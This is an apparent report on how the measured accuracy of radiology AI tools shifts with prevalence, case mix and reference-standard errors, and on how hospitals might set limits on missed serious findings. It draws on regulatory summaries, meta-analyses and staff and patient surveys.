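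Usher-Smith and colleagues then simulated a population with one clearly healthy group, one clearly ill group and few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the original population at the same prevalence. Matching a study on prevalence alone is therefore not enough to ensure the same sensitivity and specificity. Many findings in radiology also vary along a continuous scale, such as the width of a lung nodule or the volume of a bleed, and a tool does worse near the small end.

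Referral changes the spectrum of patients both with and without the disease, because a doctor has already sorted them before the tool is used. In an invented example, 10,000 people have a chest X-ray at a general practice and 100 of them have lung cancer, which is obvious in 60 and subtle in 40. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 500 have old scars that look like cancer and the rest have clear lungs. A tool flags 90% of the obvious cancers, 40% of the subtle ones, 40% of the scarred lungs and 3% of the clear ones. The practice refers 95% of the patients with obvious cancers, half of those with subtle ones, half of those with scars and 2% of those with clear lungs. The specialist clinic then uses the same tool on the referred patients.

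| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 515 |
| Obvious cancers | 60 | 57 |
| Subtle cancers | 40 | 20 |
| Scarred lungs without cancer | 500 | 250 |
| Clear lungs | 9,400 | 188 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 77% |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% |

The software works the same way in both places. Its measured sensitivity is higher at the clinic because the practice referred more of the obvious cancers, and its measured specificity is lower because more than half of the clinic's healthy patients have scars. A manufacturer that tested the tool at the clinic would overestimate its sensitivity in general practice by 7 percentage points and underestimate its specificity there by 19.

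A different referral route can reverse the change in sensitivity. If patients with obvious cancer go straight to treatment, the clinic might see 10 obvious cancers and 40 subtle ones, and the tool's sensitivity there would be 50%. This may be one reason why Vijfschagt and colleagues found no consistent direction. They suggest other reasons as well. Before referral, sinus disease may be milder and the people doing the ultrasound less experienced. General practitioners may call more moles suspicious because they fear missing a melanoma.

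### Readers who expect little disease

People also change how they read when disease is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. It also cites studies in which radiological readers detected fewer pulmonary emboli and wrist fractures at lower prevalence.

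*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on the effect. People's ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably with prevalence. But their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they report a target, became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations at low prevalence, a very large effect. People searching for rare targets therefore miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms, like software with a raised alert threshold.

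The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices, or for medical images than for the other stimuli with enough data to compare. But the true effect in hospitals may be smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right, and radiologists rarely get feedback that quickly.

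The best evidence from a working hospital comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance.

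The two readings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but the setting can itself affect performance. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' clinical and laboratory readings of the same mammograms and found they performed better in the clinic. The Boston result also depends on only 15 missed cancers out of 50, so the clinical miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

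Other radiology experiments found little or no effect on accuracy. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, and told them beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal, or told them nothing. The ROC analysis showed no significant difference, but the radiologists looked for longer when they expected more disease. According to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalysed this experiment and a similar one, they spent 8–10 seconds on a normal X-ray at the lowest stated prevalence and 17–18 seconds at the highest. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on reading scans for lung cancer, also reports no effect of expected prevalence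 on diagnostic performance.

Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, showed 13 trainee radiologists the same ten videos of the inside of the bowel three times. The researchers told them that the videos came from populations where 20%, 50% or 80% of people had an abnormality, and the trainees found 71%, 86% and 75% of the polyps respectively. If expecting more abnormalities really improved detection, the trainees should have found the most polyps when told the prevalence was 80%. Only five of the videos contained a polyp, and two difficult videos probably produced most of the difference.

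These results conflict less with the Boston study than they seem to. Reed and Fanshawe changed what readers were told, while the share of abnormal images stayed at 50%. Neither tested a prevalence close to the 1% or less that is normal in screening. An ROC analysis can also miss a change of criterion, because a stricter reader moves along the same curve and the area under it stays the same. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment by Gur's group that fits this. In that experiment, prevalence didn't alter the area under the curve, but a reanalysis found that it did alter readers' confidence in their ratings.

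Readers may also adjust to the scans they have just seen, even if nobody tells them the prevalence. Willis (2012) studied junior doctors interpreting X-rays and considers this the most plausible reason their sensitivity and specificity varied with prevalence. Radiologists probably miss a larger share of cases when disease is very rare, but nobody has measured well how much larger. A hospital shouldn't add 18 percentage points to its radiologists' miss rate because of one study, or assume that the miss rate from a laboratory study in which half the scans were positive applies to screening.

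### Errors in the reference standard

Measured sensitivity can fall at low prevalence even if the tool, the patients and the readers haven't changed. If the reference standard wrongly labels a healthy patient as ill and the tool doesn't flag them, the result counts as a miss. When disease is rare, these false misses can outnumber the real ones.

The brain-bleed tool from the beginning has a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 90%. If the experts who label the scans recognise 98% of the bleeds and 98% of the scans without one, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's, then on 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 1% they correctly label 98 of the 100 bleeds. They also label 198 of the 9,900 other scans as bleeds. The study therefore has 296 scans labelled as bleeds, two-thirds of them wrongly. The tool flags about 93 of the 98 real bleeds and 20 of the 198 others, so its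 measured sensitivity is 113 / 296, or 38%.

| True prevalence | Real bleeds labelled as bleeds | Other scans labelled as bleeds | Labelled bleeds that the tool flags | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,940 | 140 | 2,807 | 91% | 89% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 949 | 82% | 90% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 113 | 38% | 90% |

The general formula, with prevalence written as p and the reference standard's own sensitivity and specificity as Se(ref) and Sp(ref), is:

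measured sensitivity = [p × Se(ref) × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(ref)) × (1 − specificity)] / [p × Se(ref) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(ref))]

Measured sensitivity is the share of scans that both the reference standard and the tool call positive, divided by the share that the reference standard calls positive. In the example, nearly all the error in this figure comes from the experts calling 2% of healthy scans bleeds. If they never did this, the measured sensitivity would be exactly 95% at every prevalence, even if they still missed 2% of the bleeds.

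Measured specificity, by contrast, falls as prevalence rises, because bleeds that the experts missed make up more of the scans labelled normal, and the tool's correct flags on them count as false alarms. At a prevalence of 80%, this tool's measured specificity would be 84%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* also shows the error in sensitivity shrinking and the error in specificity growing as prevalence rises. Imperfect reference standards could therefore account for part of the link between prevalence and accuracy in the large analyses.

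The formula no longer holds if the tool and the experts tend to make the same mistakes. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) explains that shared errors can make measured accuracy too high, and that they are likely when the test and the reference standard rely on the same evidence. This is often the case in radiology, where the software and the experts look at the same scan. If the tool flagged all 198 of the wrongly labelled scans, its measured sensitivity at 1% prevalence would be 98%, above its true sensitivity. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than chance appeared to have some skill because the reference standard shared its errors.

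An evaluator who knows how accurate the reference standard is can correct for it. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. For the number of patients who are truly ill, they reduce to:

truly ill = [all patients × Sp(ref) − patients labelled healthy] / [Se(ref) + Sp(ref) − 1]

In the example this gives (9,800 − 9,704) / 0.96, or 100 bleeds, which is correct. The same algebra recovers the tool's sensitivity of 95%. At low prevalence, though, a small error in the specificity assumed for the experts can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If their specificity is really 98% but the evaluator assumes 98.5%, the tool's corrected sensitivity comes out at 66%. If the evaluator assumes 97.5%, it comes out at 186%, which is impossible.

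Better labels are a safer remedy, and at low prevalence they take little extra work, because a second panel could recheck only the 296 scans that the first one labelled as bleeds. If it corrected nine in ten of the false labels, measured sensitivity would rise from 38% to 81%. The panel should recheck all 296, including those the tool flagged, without seeing the tool's answers. For some diseases, another kind of test, such as a biopsy or later follow-up, can confirm the positives and avoid most of the shared errors.

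### What changes for the software and what for the radiologist

Software with a fixed threshold scores each scan independently of the others, so a scan that scores 0.7 on a day with 50 bleeds also scores 0.7 on a day with none. A radiologist may read the same scan differently depending on how common bleeds are that day.

| What differs at the new hospital | Software with a fixed threshold | Radiologist |
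|---|---|---|
| Disease is milder or harder to see | Sensitivity falls | Sensitivity falls, perhaps by a different amount |
| More healthy patients have look-alike findings | Specificity falls | Specificity falls, perhaps by a different amount |
| Positive scans are rarer, but otherwise the same | No change | Probably more misses and fewer false alarms |
| The reference standard makes more errors | Only the measured figures change | Only the measured figures change |

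Radiologists' habits can still affect the software's measured sensitivity. If their routine reports serve as the reference standard, any extra cases they miss at low prevalence can inflate that figure, as described earlier.

Software can also perform worse on images that look unlike those in its tests, such as images from a different scanner. Without labelled scans, this is hard to distinguish from a change in prevalence, because both alter how often the tool flags a scan. The brain-bleed tool flags about 11% of scans at a prevalence of 1%. If it flags 18.5% at a new hospital, the prevalence there may be 10%, or it may still be 1% and the specificity may have fallen from 90% to 82%.

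*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method that uses features of the images as well as the tool's output to identify whether a change is in prevalence, image characteristics or both. According to the paper, correcting for a prevalence shift when the images have changed instead can drastically worsen a tool's results. A hospital should therefore find out why the flag rate differs before recalibrating.

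### Carrying a published figure to a new hospital

The hospital should start by comparing its patients with those in the study. It needs to know who ordered the scans and why, which tests the patients had already had, how severe the disease was, and which other conditions the patients without the disease had. It should also check that its scanners, software version, alert threshold and reference standard match the study's. If the prevalence differs a lot but nothing else seems to, the hospital has probably overlooked another difference.

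If the case mix differs, the hospital can restandardise, which means reweighting the published results to its own mix:

expected sensitivity = sum over all subtypes of (subtype's share of local cases × sensitivity for that subtype)

For example, a trauma centre tests a tool on 200 brain bleeds. The tool catches 116 of 120 large bleeds (96.7%) and 56 of 80 small ones (70%), for an overall sensitivity of 86%. At a second hospital, which mostly scans people after minor falls, only 30% of the bleeds are large. The expected sensitivity there is 0.3 × 96.7% + 0.7 × 70%, or 78%.

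The second hospital can estimate its mix of subtypes from past cases, but if its radiologists missed some small bleeds, its records will contain too few of them and the 78% may be slightly optimistic. The subtypes are also rough categories. "Small" bleeds at the trauma centre may be larger on average than "small" bleeds after a minor fall, and reweighting can't correct for that. If the study doesn't report subtypes and the vendor can't supply them, the hospital can look for another study with a prevalence and referral route closer to its own.

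Specificity needs to be handled the same way, using subtypes of healthy patients. In the Danish chest X-ray comparison described earlier, specificity for airspace disease was much lower on X-rays with several other findings. If a tool's specificity is 90% on simple X-rays and 50% on complicated ones, its overall specificity would be 88% in a clinic where 95% of the healthy patients have simple X-rays, and 62% in an intensive care unit where 30% do.

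The hospital should then widen the interval around the new estimate, because the small bleeds now count for more and the study had only 80 of them. Hospitals also differ in ways that no subtype captures. Statisticians allow for these differences with a prediction interval, which covers the result expected in a new place, whereas a confidence interval covers only the average. The prediction interval can be far wider. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the confidence interval for the average shift in criterion ran from about 1.5 to 2.1 standard deviations, and the prediction interval ran from 0.1 to 3.5.

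The last row below assumes that the tool's sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even after reweighting. Estimating the actual variation would require testing the same tool at several hospitals.

| Estimate for the second hospital | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure, unchanged | 86% | 81–91% |
| Reweighted to the local mix | 78% | 71–85% |
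| Reweighted, with variation between hospitals | 78% | 66–90% |

If 4% of the second hospital's scans show a bleed, the published figure predicts about six missed bleeds per 1,000 scans and the reweighted figure about nine. The widest interval runs from four to 14. These predictions are for the software alone. No comparable formula exists for radiologists who read scans with the software, so the hospital would need results from radiologists working at a similar prevalence.

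## Setting a limit on missed serious findings

A hospital that has estimated how many bleeds a tool will miss among its own patients must still decide whether that number is acceptable. No general limit exists. US and EU device rules contain no maximum miss rate, and neither does ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. People who need a limit usually take it from an earlier device's test, doctors' own error rates, another branch of medicine or the manufacturer's risk analysis.

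These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things. Few are specific to critical misses, meaning missed findings that needed urgent action or could cause serious harm.

### Pass marks for single devices

Several makers of brain-bleed triage tools have used a target of 80%. Innolitics lists a goal of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity for Viz ICH. It lists a stricter goal for Heuron ICH, whose 95% confidence intervals for both measures had to be entirely above 80%.

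Scaida BrainCT-ICH, cleared in November 2025, had the same target as Heuron ICH. According to the FDA summary, the company tested it on 294 scans, about 188 of which showed a bleed. Sensitivity was 86.7% (confidence interval 81.1% to 90.8%), or 25 missed bleeds. By the same statistical method, the tool could have missed at most 26 and still passed.

Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to reach 80% guards against a lucky result in a small test, but it allows a higher miss rate in a larger one. A tool can pass after missing just under 14% of bleeds in a test with 188 of them, or about 18% in a test with 2,000. The summary gives no clinical reason for choosing 80%. At a prevalence of 10%, a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 20 bleeds in every 1,000 scans.

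A lenient pass mark is easier to defend for triage, because a radiologist still reads every scan. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a version of Annalise Enterprise for detecting acute infarcts, areas of brain tissue that have died because an artery is blocked. The FDA summary says the software never moves a scan down the queue and warns users not to treat a missing alert as proof that there is no infarct. A hospital that is reassured by unflagged scans is therefore relying on a pass mark meant for a different use.

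Published pass marks can also look more rigorous than they are, because a tool can't fail a limit chosen after its results are known. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which the FDA cleared in 2021, checks chest X-rays for pleural effusion and pneumothorax. Innolitics lists its acceptance criteria as an AUC above 0.95 and lower confidence limits above 0.85 for sensitivity and specificity. The tool met them, with sensitivities of 89.9% for effusion and 88.9% for pneumothorax. But the company's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes only a lower target as prespecified, a sensitivity and specificity above 0.80 in an internal test. For the main studies, it reports only that the results exceeded 0.85. The company may have set that limit beforehand, but readers can't tell from the summary.

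The same summary shows that comparison with a predicate limits the miss rate only loosely. The FDA found Lunit's tool substantially equivalent to its main predicate, HealthCXR, although Lunit's tool missed about 10% of pleural effusions and HealthCXR missed about 3% (a sensitivity of 96.7%). Each company used its own X-rays, so the true gap may be smaller.

The best-known precedent for a tool that works without a doctor comes from eye care. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR in ten US primary care practices. The trial's endpoints were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity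 below 77.5%.

IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, with a confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Because the interval extends below 85%, the trial didn't prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%. A buyer who wants to be reasonably sure of the miss rate should plan for up to 18%, not 15%.

Abràmoff and colleagues also reported the serious cases separately, which many device summaries don't. When the reference standard was retinal photographs alone, 38 patients had sight-threatening disease and the tool missed one (3%). When the standard also included a more detailed retinal scan, there were 51 such patients and the tool missed four (8%). With only 51 patients, the true miss rate under the second standard could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

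### Matching clinicians

Requiring a tool to miss no more than doctors do still involves choosing a number, because someone has to decide which human error rate to use. The most quoted rate is 3–5%. Knowable Magazine repeated it in 2026, along with an estimate of 40 million errors worldwide each year. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* shows that this estimate comes from applying a 4% error rate to a billion examinations.

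The 3–5% is a share of all examinations and includes false alarms, so it is not a miss rate, and it is not a rate of serious errors either. The table compares it with narrower rates. The second and third rows come from *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), in which consultants reviewed 993 urgent CT and MRI scans. The head CT figure is a pooled result cited in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*. The brain-bleed figure comes from *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021), and the last row comes from one of the studies collected in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

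| Readers and scans | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, day-to-day work | 3–5% | Errors of any kind, per examination |
| Residents on call, urgent CT and MRI | 14.5% | Discrepancies of any size, per examination |
| The same residents and scans | 1.8% | Major discrepancies, per examination |
| Second readings of head CT | 0.8% | Major discrepancies, per examination |
| Routine reports, emergency head CT | 10.9% | Missed bleeds, per bleed |
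| Lung cancer on chest X-ray | 19% | Missed cancers, per cancer |

A tool that made serious errors on 4% of head scans would have five times the rate of major discrepancies in the fourth row, yet its vendor could truthfully describe 4% as within the usual human range of 3–5%.

Measured human error rates also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for errors. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, a hospital used Aidoc's tool to recheck 2,916 head scans and found two bleeds that the reports had missed, or 0.07% of scans. The Stockholm study described earlier used three tools and two radiologists, and found that the first reader had missed bleeds on 0.6% of scans. The more thorough check probably explains some of the difference.

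The choice of clinician matters as much as the choice of rate, because whether a tool matches clinicians depends on which clinician it is compared with. In Stockholm, Järlevi and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between Aidoc and the first reader, usually a trainee on call. The second reader, a board-certified colleague who checks the trainee's work, had significantly higher sensitivity than Aidoc.

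Requiring a tool only to match clinicians is a very weak limit where clinicians miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the trial's reference standard would have found. A tool could match the lowest of those figures and still miss two-thirds of patients with the disease.

Even with the right comparison, a study can't prove that two miss rates are exactly equal. Researchers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the miss rate they will accept, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within it. In the 2021 head CT study, routine reports missed 29 of 267 bleeds and the software missed 33. The software's miss rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points better to 7 points worse.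 These data would be enough to establish non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points, but not with a margin of 5.

Setting a margin means accepting a number of additional missed findings. In that study 5.4% of the scans showed a bleed, so a 10-point margin allows up to 5.4 additional missed bleeds per 1,000 scans. The same margin is a larger relative increase for radiologists who miss fewer bleeds. Five points would double the misses of a radiologist who misses 5% of bleeds, but add only a sixth to those of one who misses 30%.

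Sensitivity can decline over successive products if each one only has to come close to the last. With a 5-point margin, it could fall from 95% to 90%, then 85%, then 80%, without any product failing its test. Statisticians call this biocreep. The 510(k) route allows something similar, since a new tool's predicate may itself have been weaker than the tool before it. A fixed floor, such as the 80% for Scaida, limits the total decline. Comparing every new product with radiologists instead of with the previous product would prevent most of the decline.

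### Rule-out limits in emergency medicine

Emergency doctors have an explicit limit on missed cases of pulmonary embolism, a dangerous disease, while radiology has no such limit. When they suspect an embolism, they use a checklist and a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they break down, to decide who can safely skip a CT scan. The failure rate, which equals one minus the NPV, is the share of patients who skip the scan and turn out to have had a clot, usually judged over the next three months.

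*How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* explains why doctors want a low failure rate but can't scan everyone. Without treatment, about half of embolisms recur within three months, and 10% of embolisms with symptoms are fatal. But only one in 10 to 20 patients investigated has an embolism. *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* applies a standard that requires a failure rate below 2% and an upper confidence limit below 2.7%.

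That second study shows that a strict limit can mean scanning more patients. It looked at two quick D-dimer tests that doctors can do on the spot, and covered 2,701 outpatients, a fifth of whom had an embolism. With the usual checklist cutoff, both tests exceeded the limit. With a cutoff low enough to meet it, doctors could rule out an embolism in only 23.8% of patients with one test and 12.4% with the other, compared with 35% in an earlier study that used the usual cutoff. The rest would have needed a scan.

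When a disease is rare, a fixed limit on the failure rate (the share of cleared patients who have the disease) allows a large share of cases to be missed. In *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (2025), 41 of 748 primary care patients had an embolism. The rule cleared 603 patients and missed three embolisms, which is a failure rate of 0.5% but 7% of all the embolisms. A limit of 2% would have allowed 12 misses, or 29% of the embolisms. All three missed patients were among the 134 whom the rule had cleared despite a moderately raised D-dimer. The failure rate in that group was 2.2%, and the overall rate was lower because none of the other 469 cleared patients had an embolism.

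The same limit is hard to meet where the disease is common. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* found that failure rates generally rose with prevalence. Among patients in hospital or a nursing home, the rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.1%, depending on the checklist and D-dimer cutoff, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals.

*Towards a tailored diagnostic standard for future diagnostic studies in pulmonary embolism* (Dronkers, van Der Hulle and colleagues, 2017) proposed, on behalf of a committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis, that the tolerated failure rate should rise with prevalence instead of being the same everywhere. Researchers would then no longer reject a method just because they tested it on sicker patients. The drawback is that a patient on a hospital ward would have to accept a higher chance of an undetected clot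 than a patient at a general practice.

Radiology can more safely adopt the idea of a maximum failure rate than the 2% figure itself. That figure reflects the danger of an untreated embolism and the downsides of scanning people who don't have one, and both differ for brain bleeds and cancers. In breast screening, where fewer than ten women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, software that never flagged anything would have a failure rate below 1% and would easily meet the 2% limit.

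### Risk management by the manufacturer

ISO 14971 starts from harm to the patient. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with criteria it set beforehand. It then reduces the risks and weighs those that remain against the device's benefits. US rules overlap with this by requiring a hazard analysis for triage software. The standard prescribes the procedure but lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

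This method is useful because it accounts for how a hospital uses the tool. At a sensitivity of 95% and a prevalence of 10%, the brain-bleed tool from the beginning misses 5 bleeds per 1,000 scans. In triage, a radiologist still finds most of these bleeds, only later. If one such delay in 50 causes lasting harm, the risk is 1 in 10,000 scans. If the tool instead cleared scans by itself, with the same miss rate, and half the missed bleeds caused lasting harm, the risk would be 25 in 10,000.

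The method's weakness is that two of its numbers are judgements. The first is the share of delays that cause harm. Few companies have good data on this, and if the share is one in ten rather than one in 50, the triage risk is five times higher. The second is the acceptable level of risk, which the manufacturer sets. A manufacturer that accepts lasting harm in up to 1 in 1,000 scans would approve only the triage use, but with a limit of 1 in 100 it would approve both.

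The standard ranks safer design first among ways of reducing risk, then protective measures, then warnings to the user. For a brain-bleed tool, lowering the alert threshold would be a design change. The warning on Annalise Enterprise falls in the last group, and it works only if a busy doctor remembers that the absence of a flag means very little. Hospitals rarely see the manufacturer's full risk file, but they can ask what share of missed bleeds the manufacturer assumed would cause harm, and whether a radiologist was meant to read every scan.

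### One limit, three verdicts

The measure used to state a limit can matter more than the number. Suppose 10% of head scans at a hospital show a bleed, and the hospital decides that the tool above, with its 5% miss rate, is only just good enough. It could state the limit as a miss rate of at most 5%, an NPV of at least 99.4%, or at most 5 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans. For a tool with a specificity of 90%, these three limits are equivalent at that hospital. The table shows the highest miss rate that each would allow elsewhere.

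| Prevalence | Limit of 5% on the miss rate | Limit of 99.4% on the NPV | Limit of 5 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 5% | about 1.3% | about 1.7% |

A tool that missed half of all bleeds would satisfy two of the three versions at 1% prevalence. At 30% prevalence, even the tool that the first hospital accepted would fail those two versions.

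Published results show the same conflict. The table below covers two of the Stockholm tools, two of the three tools in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, and the tool in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026). That study examined patients after doctors had treated a blocked brain artery from inside the vessel.

| Tool and patients | Prevalence | Miss rate | NPV | Missed bleeds per 1,000 scans |
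|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, tool A | 4.5% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 17.4 |
| Stockholm, Aidoc | 4.5% | 9.7% | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| Routine practice, AI-1 | 48% | 2.6% | 96.9% | 12.5 |
| Routine practice, AI-2 | 21% | 4.6% | 98.7% | 9.7 |
| After stroke treatment | 40% | 4.1% | 96.9% | 16.2 |

A hospital that required an NPV of at least 98% would accept tool A, which missed more than a third of the bleeds, and reject AI-1, which missed about one in 40. It would also reject the radiologists in the stroke study, whose routine reports missed 8.1% of the bleeds and had an NPV of 94.7%. A 5% limit on the miss rate would exclude Aidoc, although it had the fewest missed bleeds per 1,000 scans. Only AI-2 would meet both requirements and a limit of 10 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans.

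The miss rate is the best of the three for judging the software, because it doesn't automatically improve when the disease is rare. The number of missed bleeds per 1,000 scans is better for judging what will happen to a hospital's patients. A hospital could reasonably set a limit on each. It should also state which findings count as serious and whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. Danish researchers have addressed the first of these by grading misses by severity. Software can meet a limit on misses alone by flagging nearly every scan, so the hospital also has to weigh false alarms when it chooses a threshold.

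### What staff and patients tolerate

Many people want AI to make fewer mistakes than doctors do. A survey in Copenhagen measured this preference after Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital introduced software that grades osteoarthritis on knee X-rays and a local expert judged that it had got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the introduction but had never decided how many errors it would accept.

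In February 2022, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues polled radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators they worked with at a morning conference (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). On average, respondents tolerated an error rate of 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for human readers. In an earlier test, the software had an error rate of 13% and human readers 10–14%, so both would have exceeded the limit for AI.

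The survey covered only 44people in one department that was used to AI, and the condition it asked about is not life-threatening. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The researchers also excluded a 45th person, who tolerated an error rate of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. With that person included, the averages would be about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

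Larger and later studies mostly have similar findings, with one exception. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), which covered eye, skin and radiology specialists, 64.1% wanted screening software to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of software that advises a specialist. If respondents set these standards only because they feared harm, the second figure should be lower, because a specialist checks the advice. They may have seen no use for advice from software that performs no better than they do.

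Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They found human error understandable but expected technology in health care to work without mistakes.

The exception is *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), in which patients with disease in the central retina ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. They cared little whether a person or AI made the decision, and almost not at all which of them checked it. Some still wrote that nobody should use AI for this. The method may explain much of the contrast, because people can ask for perfection from AI when questioned directly but have to give something up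 for it when ranking options.

### The case for a stricter limit

Two of the Swedish women raised the argument about scale. A radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, but faulty software can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same tool to detect brain bleeds, each sees 20 bleeds a week, and an update lowers the tool's sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Each hospital then misses about two more bleeds a week, which its staff could easily attribute to chance, but together the hospitals miss about 100 more.

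This is a serious risk, but a stricter limit on the miss rate would do little to reduce it, because the tool might have met any limit before the update. Releasing updates to a few hospitals first and pooling their results would help more. Software also has the advantage that the company can correct a fault at every hospital at once. People's errors are not independent either, because some bleeds are hard for everyone. In Stockholm, Aidoc missed 17 bleeds and the first reader missed 24, and seven of these were the same. If the two had missed bleeds independently, the expected overlap would have been about two.

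A second argument is that it is unclear who is responsible when software misses something. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes a Wisconsin appeals court that distinguished error from negligence. A radiologist who reads an X-ray with reasonable care isn't negligent for overlooking something that most colleagues would have seen. Software can't take more or less care, so courts can't easily apply this test to it. They would have to ask whether the company tested the software properly, or whether the hospital should have used it at all.

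Juries don't always observe the distinction even for doctors. The same review reports that the outcome of malpractice suits often depends on how badly the patient was injured, not on whether the doctor was negligent. Hindsight makes this worse. In one study the review describes, reviewers looked at earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did. A published miss rate might help a hospital in court by showing that some misses are unavoidable, or hurt it by showing that the hospital knew about them.

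A stricter limit would mean fewer such cases, but it wouldn't settle who pays for them, which a contract can do. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for the tool's results in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. If more companies did the same, patients would have someone to claim from whatever the error rate, and companies would have a financial reason to keep that rate low.

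The third argument concerns mistakes that a person would not make. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that AI will make some of these even when it is more reliable on average. The nodule tool in Sheffield, described earlier, missed masses larger than 30 mm. Such errors may be hard for doctors to anticipate and for patients to forgive. But a radiologist who reads the whole image is likely to notice a large mass that the tool missed, so such a miss may be less dangerous than one the radiologist would also make. If no radiologist reads the scan, a stricter limit on missed findings that are obvious and dangerous makes sense.

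### The case for an equal limit

The main argument for holding AI and people to the same limit is that patients are also harmed when a hospital rejects a useful tool. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy and half of them see an ophthalmologist. If the ophthalmologists detect 73% of the cases they see, the highest of the figures above, they would find 365. IDx-DR, with a sensitivity of 87.2%, would find more than that if it reached at least 42% of the 1,000, and 785 if it reached 90%. A regulator that required a sensitivity of 95% would have kept the tool off the market and left most of the 1,000 undiagnosed.

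Lenskjold and colleagues similarly doubt that AI should always face a lower limit, provided that it meets reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments. They also ask whether slightly worse accuracy might be acceptable if the software frees radiologists for more difficult scans. This trade-off is harder to justify, because the patients whose disease the tool misses do not benefit from the radiologists' extra time.

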